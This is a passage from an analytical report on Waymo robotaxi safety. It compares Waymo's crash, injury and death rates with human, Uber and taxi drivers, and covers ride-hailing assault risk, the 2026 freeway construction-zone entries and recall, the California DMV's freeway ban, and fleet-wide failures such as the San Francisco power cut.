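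Other facts point to a lower rate. The IIHS figure includes fast suburban roads and motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, according to Kalra and Paddock. At least 37% of the human drivers' crashes were on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more, compared with 6% of Waymo's. Crashes at higher speeds are more likely to kill, so San Francisco's slow, crowded streets could have many serious injuries but relatively few deaths. It is unclear which effect is larger.

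The human rate also changes over time. American road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock credit much of the decline to better vehicles.

### Why Waymo does not report deaths separately

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a comparison of deaths alone to be statistically significant. It has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to add the category later.

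At the IIHS rate, Waymo is right that the difference in fatal crashes is not statistically significant. But its page already lists some comparisons that are not significant, such as 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against 13 expected from human drivers. It could also list two fatal crashes against about six expected, and state the uncertainty.

Instead of a count, Waymo cites a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence that the software avoids the human driving mistakes that kill people. The simulation can't measure deaths that only software would cause, because human drivers started every crash in the set.

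The main argument for combining deaths with serious injuries, as Waymo does for now, is that it gives about ten times as much data. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over Waymo's miles, but only about 6 fatal ones. Whether a crash kills someone or seriously injures them also depends partly on luck, such as the victim's age and how soon an ambulance arrives. Waymo adds that counting serious injuries without deaths could make a system that killed people look safe.

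The drawback is that serious injuries far outnumber deaths in the total. A hypothetical fleet with 12 fatal crashes and 10 serious-injury crashes over the same distance would have a total of 22, which is 62% below the human figure, even though it had twice as many fatal crashes as human drivers.

Waymo's 95% reduction is based on three crashes, and the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe both meet its criteria for the count. If Waymo had the police reports for both, two of its three crashes were fatal, while about one in ten of the human crashes would be. The reduction would then come mostly from nonfatal injury crashes, with one against about 52 expected. The numbers are too small to show that Waymo prevents deaths less well than injuries, but the 95% figure is not an estimate of the reduction in deaths.

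## Safety compared with Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers

Waymo and IIHS both compare robotaxis with all local drivers, but a passenger chooses between a robotaxi and someone who drives for a living. Waymo says no public data cover taxi or ride-hailing drivers' crashes and mileage "across a wide range of outcomes", so researchers have used narrower data from sensors in ride-hailing cars and from crash reports that Uber files with the state. The results favor Waymo by a wide margin for injury crashes but show no visible advantage over Uber for deaths.

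### Cruise's benchmark for ride-hailing drivers

In 2023, Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) published a crash rate for ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, which Cruise used to judge its robotaxis. The rate could not be calculated from national data because police record only the more damaging crashes and mileage estimates don't distinguish between types of street, according to UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023).

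Flannagan's team used data that cars recorded about their own movements while ride-hailing drivers worked in them from 2016 to 2018. The Michigan institute followed 1,149 cars over 5.4 million miles. Virginia Tech's transportation institute used more precise instruments to follow 89 cars over 0.4 million miles (Chen and Shladover, 2024, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*). Some cars were in both groups, so the researchers could estimate how many crashes each set of equipment missed. The study covered the whole city except roads with speed limits above 35 mph.

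| Measure | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Michigan cars | 36.2 |
| Virginia Tech cars | 50.5 |
| Both, after a model adds missed crashes | 64.9 |
| Both, only the more severe crashes | 11.8 |

The combined rate is one crash every 15,414 miles, but about seven in ten of the recorded crashes were in the mildest category, impacts below 5 mph. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* describes the other 66 as having a "meaningful risk of injury", whether or not anyone was hurt.

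Cruise said that over its first million driverless miles it had 65% fewer collisions than ride-hailing drivers, 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury and 94% fewer in which its car was the main contributor. For the last figure, Cruise assumed that human drivers are mainly responsible for half of their crashes.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, supported the research, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. Both had an interest in a high human crash rate, since it made their robotaxis look safer. A General Motors subsidiary owned the Michigan cars, and Cruise developed the model that combined the two sets of data. Chen and Shladover suspect that the 64.9 figure is too high. The model may count a crash twice when its two records don't match exactly. Also, the rate the researchers trusted most came from a small area,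 and they applied a higher one to the whole city. The figure for severe crashes is more dependable because the two sets of equipment agreed on those.

### Uber's crash reports to the state

Jiayu Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, compared robotaxis directly with Uber in a study sponsored by the DMV. California requires Uber and Lyft to report their trips and crashes to the CPUC each year. Chen and Shladover used Uber's report for 2020 because Lyft's was only 30% complete and both companies redacted much of the following year's reports. For driverless cars, they combined mileage filed with the CPUC with crashes from federal crash reports. All the driving was in San Francisco.

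| Service | Period | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Test cars with a safety driver, several companies | 2020 to 2022 | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | September 2022 to August 2023 | 1.0 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, free rides | March 2022 to August 2023 | 0.46 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | June 2022 to August 2023 | 0.27 | 17 | 63.9 |

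Waymo's crash rate is 9% below Uber's, but 14 crashes are too few to show a real difference. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could have been from about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles. Chen and Shladover drew no conclusion about which service was safer.

They also pointed out that robotaxi operators had to report far more minor crashes than Uber drivers, who might not report a scraped bumper. The true Uber rate is probably higher than 15.5, so Waymo probably compares better with Uber than the table suggests. The instrumented ride-hailing cars are a fairer comparison on this point because they also recorded light contacts. Waymo's rate of 14.1 is 61% below the Michigan cars' rate and 78% below the combined rate. Even the top of Waymo's range is about a third below the Michigan rate.

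Cruise's crash rate is much higher in this table than its own announcement implied. A 65% reduction from 64.9 would leave about 23 crashes per million miles, but Chen and Shladover found around 60, roughly the same as the ride-hailing drivers. Part of the gap may come from mileage, since they counted 0.73 million Cruise miles and Cruise had already announced a million. Crash rates relative to Uber therefore differed between robotaxi companies, and Waymo's good results are weak evidence about the next company to get a permit.

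Injuries are a better basis for comparison because people are less likely to ignore them. Someone alleged an injury in 518 of Uber's 2,158 crashes, or 3.7 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's published Bay Area rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. None of Waymo's 14 crashes in the Berkeley sample involved an injury. At Uber's rate per mile, Waymo would have had 3.7 injury crashes on average, and about a 2.5% chance of having none.

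The Uber figure has several flaws. Chen and Shladover counted only trips that began and ended in San Francisco, but they counted every Uber crash in the city, including those on trips to or from other cities, which makes the rate too high. The pandemic also made the year unusual by emptying the streets, and the county's transportation authority found inconsistencies in the mileage Uber reported. On the other hand, injuries that drivers didn't report lower the rate. If the true rate were half of 3.7, Waymo's would still be 64% lower.

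The CPUC could improve on these estimates by publishing the safety data Uber and Lyft already send it. The commission voted in August 2025 to release the data but had not done so by June 2026 (Rosenfeld, 2026, *California Regulators Voted to Release Ride-Hailing Safety Reports. Then They Didn't*). San Francisco officials were still asking for the collision and assault records in October (Rosenfeld, 2026, *SF Officials Call on State Agency to Release Uber, Lyft Assault Data*).

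Newer research has mostly gone back to comparing automated vehicles with drivers in general. In a 2024 study that *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reviews, Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles from California's police database. That sample is far larger than Waymo's 14 crashes, but the comparison is again with the average driver.

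### Are professional drivers safer than average?

It isn't clear that Uber drivers crash less than other drivers. Chen and Shladover expected them to be at higher risk because they tend to be younger, are more often male and drive longer hours. Uber's rate of 3.7 injury crashes per million miles is lower than Waymo's estimate of 6.71 for all human drivers in San Francisco, but about twice the 1.87 estimated from IIHS's data after adjusting for underreporting.

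Death rates suggest that Uber drivers are safer than average. Uber's first safety report recorded 107 deaths in 97 crashes connected with its service in 2017 and 2018, according to ASIS's *Uber Releases First U.S. Safety Report*. That was 0.59 deaths per 100 million miles in 2017 and 0.57 in 2018, about half the national average. The next report, for 2019 and 2020, recorded 101 deaths in 91 crashes, or about one in 20 million trips, according to Fortune (2022), and the rate was again half the national average. But the national average is a poor comparison because it includes motorcycles, drunk drivers and country roads, while about 90% of Uber's fatal crashes in the first report happened in urban areas.

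These figures allow a rough comparison with Waymo. Uber's death rates imply about 18 billion miles in 2017 and 2018, so its cars were in about 0.53 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.4 fatal crashes in its 271.3 million miles. It had two. But Uber's miles include freeways. If those were half the total, and surface streets were 2.3 times as deadly, as Waymo's national research suggests, Uber's surface-street rate would be about 0.74. Waymo would have had 2.0 fatal crashes at that rate, close to the actual two.

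Two crashes are far too few to show that Waymo and Uber are equally deadly, but these numbers also provide no evidence that Waymo prevents deaths better than Uber does. The case for Waymo over Uber depends on injuries, where the counts are much larger.

There is even less data on taxis. San Francisco's transport regulator collects complaints, mainly through the city's 311 hotline, and in 2017 it received four reports of taxi accidents involving injury, according to KQED. These reports are not a full count of crashes, and a crash rate can't be calculated without the number of taxi rides.

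### Risk per trip

A crash rate per mile covers only part of the risk of a ride, because the car also has to reach the passenger. The number of crashes to expect from one trip is:

crashes per trip = crashes per mile × (passenger miles + empty miles)

If a robotaxi has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than a human driver, it would have to drive about 5.6 times as many miles (1 ÷ 0.18) on the same trip to have the same risk of an injury crash. With the Bay Area's 90% reduction, it would have to drive 10 times as many.

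Waymo's actual ratio is much smaller. Nearly half of its California miles are empty, so its average 4.25-mile ride takes about 8.2 miles of driving. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is 5.5 injury crashes per million rides. The table gives injury crashes per million 4.25-mile rides for human drivers, using three estimates of their crash rate. Uber and Lyft drivers also drive empty between passengers, so the table includes one column with no empty miles, the assumption most favorable to them, and another with 40% of their miles empty.

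| Source of the human rate | Injury crashes per million miles | Per million rides, no empty miles | Per million rides, 40% empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's benchmark for all drivers | 6.71 | 28.5 | 47.5 |
| Uber's 2020 reports | 3.73 | 15.8 | 26.4 |
| IIHS data for all drivers, adjusted for underreporting | 1.87 | 7.9 | 13.2 |

Waymo has a lower crash rate than human drivers in every cell. Its smallest lead is 31%, against the lowest human rate and a driver with no empty miles. Against Uber's own reports, the lead is at least 65%. The no-empty-miles column may be the right one for those reports, because Chen and Shladover divided all of Uber's reported crashes by trip miles alone, so the 3.73 already includes any reported crashes on the way to a pickup.

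Empty miles could cancel only the weakest of the earlier results, the 35% reduction in all police-reportable crashes that IIHS found in San Francisco. That advantage disappears if a robotaxi drives about 1.5 times as far as a human driver would for the same ride. Waymo drives 1.9 times as far as a human driver with no empty miles, but less than 1.5 times as far as one who drives more than about a fifth of their miles empty.

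On a 4.25-mile ride, a Waymo passenger has about a 2.8 in a million chance of being in an injury crash, if empty and occupied cars crash equally often. The other 2.7 in a million is the chance of an injury crash while the Waymo is empty, when the people hurt would be pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles.

### Whether Waymo adds crashes by adding traffic

Robotaxis could also add crashes by adding trips. Waymo argues that this is unrealistic because its cars prevent more than 80% of serious crashes, so they would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes.

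The 80% figure is an arithmetic error. If Waymo took over all driving with an 82% lower crash rate, total miles would have to rise by about 460% before injury crashes increased. If it replaced no human driving, even a 1% increase in traffic would mean more crashes. The result depends on how many Waymo rides replace rides in human-driven cars.

Waymo drives 1.9 miles for each passenger mile and has 0.18 times the human rate of injury crashes, so each passenger mile carries as much crash risk as 0.35 miles of human driving. Waymo therefore reduces total injury crashes only if more than about 35% of its passenger miles replace miles in a human-driven car. With the Bay Area's 90% reduction in the crash rate, the threshold is about 19%. Counting the empty miles that human drivers no longer drive would lower both thresholds.

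Waymo calls its service comparable to human ride-hailing, and it passes this test easily if most of its riders would otherwise have gone by car. The company also cites studies in which shared driverless cars greatly reduce total mileage. Its cars in California have not yet matched those results, as they drive nearly half their miles empty.

### Assault by drivers and passengers

Besides the risk of a crash, an Uber, Lyft or taxi ride carries a risk of assault, since the driver may attack the passenger or the passenger may attack the driver. A Waymo has no driver, so neither kind of assault can happen.

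*Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, combines the national figures that Uber and Lyft published for 2021 and 2022. They include 52 fatal assaults and 4,469 reports in the five most serious categories of sexual assault. One of the companies also listed 75,693 reports of other sexual assault and misconduct, from unwanted touching to leering and explicit comments. By June 2026, the companies had published nothing for 2023 to 2025, and nothing on nonfatal physical assaults.

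Uber says it received 3,824 reports in the five categories in 2019 and 2020, and that the rate had fallen 38% since its first report. Its figure of one road death in about 20 million trips implies roughly two billion trips, so there were about two such reports per million trips. Injury crashes are more common, at about 16 per million rides based on the San Francisco figures above, though most of those injuries are probably far less serious than a sexual assault. Lyft received 4,158 reports of sexual assault from 2017 to 2019, according to Smart Cities Dive.

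Uber counts reported incidents and takes no position on whether each one happened. The counts include reports by drivers as well as riders, so a passenger's own risk is lower than the total implies. Of the 19 people who died in physical assaults in 2017 and 2018, eight were riders, seven were drivers and four were others. But many victims never report an assault. Jezebel's *New Lawsuit Accuses Uber of Deliberately Downplaying Its Sexual Assault Problem* describes a lawsuit alleging that Uber's executives deliberately minimized the number of allegations against drivers from 2017 to 2022. If that is true, Uber's figures are too low even as a count of reports.

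Courts have begun to hold Uber responsible in sexual assault cases. Federal judges handle the claims together and try a few test cases first to guide the rest. Plaintiffs won the last two of these trials, according to Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026). Uber settled the next case, brought by a woman from Texas, just before opening statements, according to Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*. Uber had already adopted stricter background checks for US drivers in June, as Moon (2026) reported in *Uber expands US driver background checks after sexual assault lawsuits*.

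In September 2026 an arbitrator awarded $40 million to the parents of a 23-year-old woman who died in traffic after her Uber driver pulled over along a Southern California highway. Uber argued that it was only a technology platform, but the arbitrator held it liable for the driver's negligence, according to Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026). A Waymo passenger would not face Uber's argument in the same form, because Waymo's own software does the driving.

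Taxi companies say assaults are rare, but they provide little data to check that claim. One national company told GAO of 17 verified physical assaults and three verified sexual assaults from 2021 through 2025, and two of the four taxi companies that GAO approached keep no database of assaults. Verified cases can't be compared with unverified reports, and GAO gives no number of taxi rides from which to calculate a rate. Police data don't separate the services well either. GAO found 424 assaults related to ride-hailing or taxis in Los Angeles from 2021 through 2023, less than 1% of all assaults reported there. San Francisco received 14 complaints of violence or physical altercations in taxis in 2017, but did not count sexual assaults separately.

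Taxis have physical protections that an ordinary Uber lacks. GAO lists partitions between driver and passenger, security cameras and vehicle markings. Ride-hailing apps offer the driver's name and photo, location sharing and a way to report trouble, and newer versions can record video of a trip.

### Harassment without a driver to help

A robotaxi has no driver who might threaten the passenger, but it also has nobody to help if someone outside does. The software stops for a person standing in front of the car, so a harasser can keep it from leaving by standing there. A human driver could reverse, pull around or shout, and might deter an attacker just by being there. A Waymo passenger can keep the doors shut and contact support staff through the screen, but staff can't physically intervene and police take time to arrive. A passenger who becomes seriously ill during the ride also has to wait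 for help to arrive.

Waymo's safety page covers only crashes, so there is no published rate of harassment of Waymo passengers to compare with Uber's two serious reports per million trips. A Waymo is the safer choice for a passenger who mainly fears the driver. Someone more worried about being stuck among hostile people on a late-night street may be better off with a trustworthy driver, but the available counts don't show how often a driver would make a difference.

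## Freeway driving and the state's order to stop it

Waymo's better record than human drivers on injury crashes comes from surface streets. Its freeway record is much shorter. On November 11, 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they had repeatedly driven into freeway construction zones. Waymo reports no injuries or collisions from the latest of these incidents, so the DMV acted on the risk of a crash.

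### Why freeway driving is a different task

A car meets fewer conflicts per mile on a freeway than in a city because freeways have no cross traffic and hardly any pedestrians or cyclists. But the higher speed makes each conflict harder to handle. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 65 mph it has nearly seven times as much energy to lose in a crash as it does at 25 mph.

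Higher speed also lengthens the stopping distance. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes firmly on a dry road (at 0.7 g) needs about 65 feet to stop from 25 mph and about 290 feet from 65 mph. The software therefore has to recognize a row of cones or a stopped truck from more than four times as far away.

A robotaxi that can't handle a situation on a city street can stop and wait for help, and the drivers behind it are moving slowly enough to react. On a freeway, a stopped car is a serious hazard, and the shoulder may be narrow, missing or inside a construction zone. The California DMV requires applicants for a deployment permit to explain how their cars would stop after a system failure, including how they would move a safe distance out of the traffic lanes where practicable and keep driving until they reach a place where they can stop under control.

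Remote assistance is also less useful at high speed. A car at 65 mph would travel about 950 feet if a staff member took ten seconds to look at the scene and reply.

Waymo may well be safer than human drivers on freeways, but probably by less than on surface streets. Of the 841 injury crashes Waymo says its cars avoided through June 2026, 531 (63%) would have been two-vehicle collisions at intersections or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, which are rare on freeways. Front-to-rear crashes are common on freeways, and Waymo's lead is smallest in those, at 48%. But its lead is large in single-vehicle and side-by-side crashes, which also happen on freeways.

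### Freeway crash rates

Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison with human drivers. The closest thing to a human freeway benchmark is its finding that surface streets have 2.3 times the fatal crash rate of freeways. Crashes at freeway speed are worse, but they are rare enough that freeways are still safer per mile.

Dividing the IIHS surface-street rate of 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles by the ratio of 2.3 gives a rough freeway rate of 0.96. By the 3/N rule, a fleet would have to drive about 310 million freeway miles without a fatal crash to show that it was safer than that. Waymo's whole rider-only record through June 2026 is shorter, and most of those miles were on surface streets.

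Comparing injury crashes could give an answer sooner. If the same ratio holds for injuries, which is uncertain, human drivers in the San Francisco area have 0.8 to 2.9 injury crashes per million freeway miles. The lower figure is derived from IIHS data, adjusted for unreported crashes, and the higher one from Waymo's own benchmark. At the lower rate, 3.7 million freeway miles without an injury crash would be enough, but a fleet with some injury crashes would need more miles.

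Outsiders can't do this calculation because Waymo does not publish its freeway miles separately. The DMV's new rules won't change that, because they require a quarterly report of the miles each car drove on public roads but don't require a breakdown by road type.

The estimate also matters for someone choosing how to get from San Francisco to Palo Alto while Waymo can't use freeways. Based on its Bay Area record, a Waymo on El Camino Real has about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. An Uber on US 101 would have between 0.8 and 2.9 if its driver were average. Waymo's rate would then be 18% to 77% lower, compared with 64% to 90% lower when both cars use surface streets. The freeway order therefore reduces Waymo's safety advantage on long Peninsula trips, because only the human driver can use the safer road.

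### Public rides, construction zones and the recall

Waymo began carrying paying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Employees and their guests had already been taking freeway rides for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin.

The first construction-zone entries that Waymo has acknowledged happened the following April. The company described them in a recall filing to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The table also includes the November entries, which the DMV described.

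| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | How the cars got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past signs closing a ramp |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past signs closing a ramp |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones closing the next lane |
| November 5 | US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | The DMV has not said |

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. Those changes did not prevent the seven entries in the Bay Area a month later.

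On May 19, a passenger posted a video, mostly audio, and said the car "blasted through cones", swerved around large trucks and sped away from the police. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces the post. Waymo's filing does not describe any single ride in that much detail, so these details are one passenger's account.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and announced the pause two days later. The pause covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. SFist (2026) pointed out that Waymo riders would not be able to take the freeway to San Francisco International over the coming holiday weekend.

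On June 8, Waymo's safety board decided to recall all 3,871 Waymos that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Recalls often require owners to take their cars to a dealer, but Waymo owns all of these cars and could send them new software. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), the company called the problem "an area of improvement" and said it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily.

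The update reached the cars between June 16 and June 29. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on June 25, but freeway rides for paying passengers did not resume until July 29, in Phoenix. The Bay Area and Los Angeles were to follow within days. Waymo said it was resuming freeway driving throughout its service area, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo.

### What went wrong in the software

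Waymo told NHTSA that its cars entered construction zones because the software failed to recognize the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

A car that misses a ramp closure sign treats the ramp as open, so it is already inside the closure by the time its sensors detect equipment or workers.

The second can happen even when the car detects every cone. Waymo has not published the details, but driving software typically generates many possible paths, gives each one a penalty for every risk or broken rule, and follows the path with the lowest total. Hitting a truck adds a far larger penalty than crossing a lane line. If the penalty for crossing a row of cones is too small, the path with the lowest total may go around a slow vehicle by passing through a gap between the cones, into an area where people may be standing in the road.

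The two failures need different fixes. The software needs better recognition to identify the closures it misses, and a larger penalty for entering the ones it identifies. Waymo did not tell NHTSA how many of the seven Bay Area entries came from each failure.

The company's first filing promised only software improvements and additional operating procedures, as NHTSA published it in June. The amended filing of July 2 is more specific. Waymo told the agency that it had:

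- improved the software's recognition of freeway construction zones
- raised the priority of construction zones relative to other freeway hazards
- made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone
- improved their response to emergency vehicles in the same situation
- changed its operations to identify planned closures better and keep cars out of them
- given remote assistance staff more ability to help a car that has entered one

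The listed changes address both failures. They also include slowing down, which reduces the harm even when a car has already made the mistake. The last two changes rely on people and planning as well as on the driving software.

### The November incidents

On November 5, about three months after freeway rides returned to the Bay Area, three Waymos entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, just south of San Francisco International Airport. Every freeway-capable Waymo had already received the recall's software fix by the end of June.

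The next day, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic behind them, usually so that someone can clear a hazard ahead. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes footage, widely shared on social media, of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

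The recall fix may not have covered the I-280 incident. Waymo had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and none of the reports places the traffic break in one. A human driver would normally understand that a patrol car weaving across every lane means traffic should stay behind it, even without signs or cones.

It is less clear whether the fix reduced the number of construction-zone entries. Counting days with entries is fairer than counting cars, which would exaggerate the differences because several cars entering the same closure are repeating one mistake. Waymo reported entries on three days in the roughly 27 weeks between the launch of public freeway rides and the May pause. After the return, there was one known day in about 14 weeks. If the fix had changed nothing, about 1.6 such days would be expected in 14 weeks,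 and the chance of one or none would be about 50%. If the fix had halved the rate, that chance would be about 80%.

So the November entries show that the problem persisted, but not whether it had become rarer. The calculation assumes that Waymo drove about as many freeway miles per week in both periods. If it drove more in the fall, the fix looks somewhat more effective. The count for the earlier period may also be too low, because Waymo's filing mentions unspecified "other events" that contributed to its decision in May.

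A more direct reason for the DMV's concern was that Waymo's corrective measures had failed twice. Waymo changed its procedures after the Phoenix entries in April, but seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area in May. It then changed its software and procedures, but three cars entered a closure in November.

### The DMV's order

The DMV imposed the restriction on November 11, effective the same day, but the public did not learn of it until November 17. It applies to both of Waymo's driverless permits, one for commercial service and one for testing. The DMV found that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports the DMV's statement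 that the latest incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to the May 18 entries.

The order appears to rest on rules the DMV adopted in April 2026. The agency's statement, as quoted by news organizations, cites no section number, but "imminent hazard" is the rules' term for emergency action. The DMV must ordinarily give a company 30 days' written notice before restricting its permit, even if it has found an unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Neither finding requires a crash. The legal blog Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which gives the agency wide discretion.

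One section of the rules lets the DMV immediately restrict a company's commercial permit when the company's "testing" poses an imminent hazard, and another lets it do so when the company's "deployment" does. Waymo does both on California freeways, so the difference probably doesn't matter here.

Waymo could ask for a hearing within five days of receiving the order, and the DMV would then have to hold one within 21 days. If Waymo used the full five days, the latest hearing date would be about December 7. Asking for a hearing does not suspend the order. In its public statements, Waymo has talked about working with the DMV to resume freeway driving and has not said it will contest the finding.

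The order bars Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets and plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Trips that would normally use a freeway may take longer.

The DMV could have banned only nighttime freeway driving. Road crews often close lanes at night, so this might have removed much of the danger to workers with less disruption to passengers. But traffic breaks can happen at any hour without warning, and Waymo's efforts to keep its cars out of planned closures had already fallen short. The freeway ban is fairly narrow compared with suspending the whole permit. It covers the type of road where the failures occurred and leaves Waymo free to drive on the streets where its safety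 record is strongest.

Waymo also stopped driverless freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, so none of its five freeway markets had it. The company said it wanted to evaluate its performance. The whole fleet shares software, so a fault in it could show up in any city, and the April entries had been in Phoenix. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reports that freeway service was still suspended nationally on November 20. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

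### Waymo's reply that nobody got hurt

Waymo's spokesperson said the US 101 encounters "did not involve any injuries or collisions", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A slow car that enters and leaves an empty stretch of closed lane does little harm. But the DMV has not published the three cars' speeds or their distance from the workers, which would show how close the cars came to hitting anyone.

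However, the absence of injuries is weak evidence that the entries were safe. Waymo's recall filing describes no collisions in the 13 earlier entries either, which would make 16 entries without a collision. Even if the entries were independent, that record would be consistent with a collision risk as high as about one in six per entry. The cars that entered together probably met similar conditions, so the record is even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

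Another possible defense is that human drivers also drive into construction zones, sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. It isn't obvious that the average human driver does so less often per mile than Waymo. Neither Waymo nor the DMV gave a human rate in its statement, and Waymo's own rate is uncertain because its freeway mileage is unknown. Waymo drove very roughly 70 million rider-only miles between January and the May pause. If a tenth of them were on freeways, the 13 entries come to about one every 540,000 freeway miles, a distance that would take someone who drives 5,000 freeway miles a year more than a century to cover.

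Seven Waymos entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day because they ran the same software, so a work crew in the wrong place could face several cars in succession. Human mistakes don't cluster this way, because one distracted driver who goes through a gap in the cones doesn't make the next drivers more likely to do it. Koopman and Widen had warned about this kind of shared failure.

Potter notes that Waymo has cited its comparisons with human drivers in earlier disputes. Those comparisons use human crash rates on surface streets, where traffic moves through closures more slowly, cars can stop more easily and workers are less likely to face traffic at 65 mph. They are a good reason to let Waymo keep operating on surface streets, as the DMV has done, but they provide little evidence of how its cars handle a closed freeway lane.

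### What Waymo must show to return

Before freeway service can resume, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Under the DMV's rules, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem, and the agency must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The rules set no numerical standard or deadline for the decision.

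How often a car makes the right choice at a closure is a better measure than crash-free freeway miles, because the entries into closures caused no reported collisions. The same 3/N rule applies, with N counting closures instead of miles. If Waymo's cars passed 300 closures with a specialist at the wheel and never tried to enter one, the data would support a failure rate below 1% per closure.

A 1% failure rate would still be too high for a large fleet. If the cars met 1,000 closures a month, they would enter ten of them. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 10,000, Waymo would need 30,000 closures without a failure, which is more than it could reasonably stage on real roads. It would have to add simulations, and the DMV would then have to judge whether the simulated closures resemble the ones crews set up on US 101, with missing cones, unusual signs and trucks parked across the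 lane.

During test drives, a specialist who sees the car heading for a gap in the cones will take over. A record of no entries into coned-off areas would therefore prove little unless Waymo reported every takeover and worked out what the software would have done next. Traffic breaks are even harder to test, because the police run them when they need to and a company can't encounter many by driving around. Waymo could rehearse them with the Highway Patrol on a closed course or replay recorded ones in simulation.

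## Failures that crash rates do not count

The three Waymos that drove into closed lanes on US 101 in November hit nobody, so they don't count toward the company's crash rate. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting a child doesn't count either.

### One program in every car

Suppose 1,000 human drivers reach traffic lights that have lost power, and each has a 1% chance of freezing in the intersection. About ten will freeze, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 robotaxis run the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that freezes every car. The average is still ten frozen cars, but either none freeze or all 1,000 do, and traffic can get around ten stopped cars much more easily than 1,000.

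Real fleets fall between these extremes because no two cars meet the same scene. Shared software also has a large advantage. Nobody can retrain every driver in a city, but a company can update every car within days, although the update fixes only the causes its engineers have found.

Waymo had recalled its software six times by June 2026, according to Parks in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* The recalls addressed problems with construction zones, school buses, floods and towed vehicles, as well as low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles.

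### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistance staff before going. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood in traffic while waiting for a response.

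A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If cars send 60 requests a minute and staff can answer 50, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, a new request waits 12 minutes. Human drivers at a dark signal don't face this delay, because each one decides alone when to go.

Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m., according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the CPUC. That is nearly two stops per car, though some accounts misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that company crews or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). City records show at least four incidents in which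 first responders moved cars.

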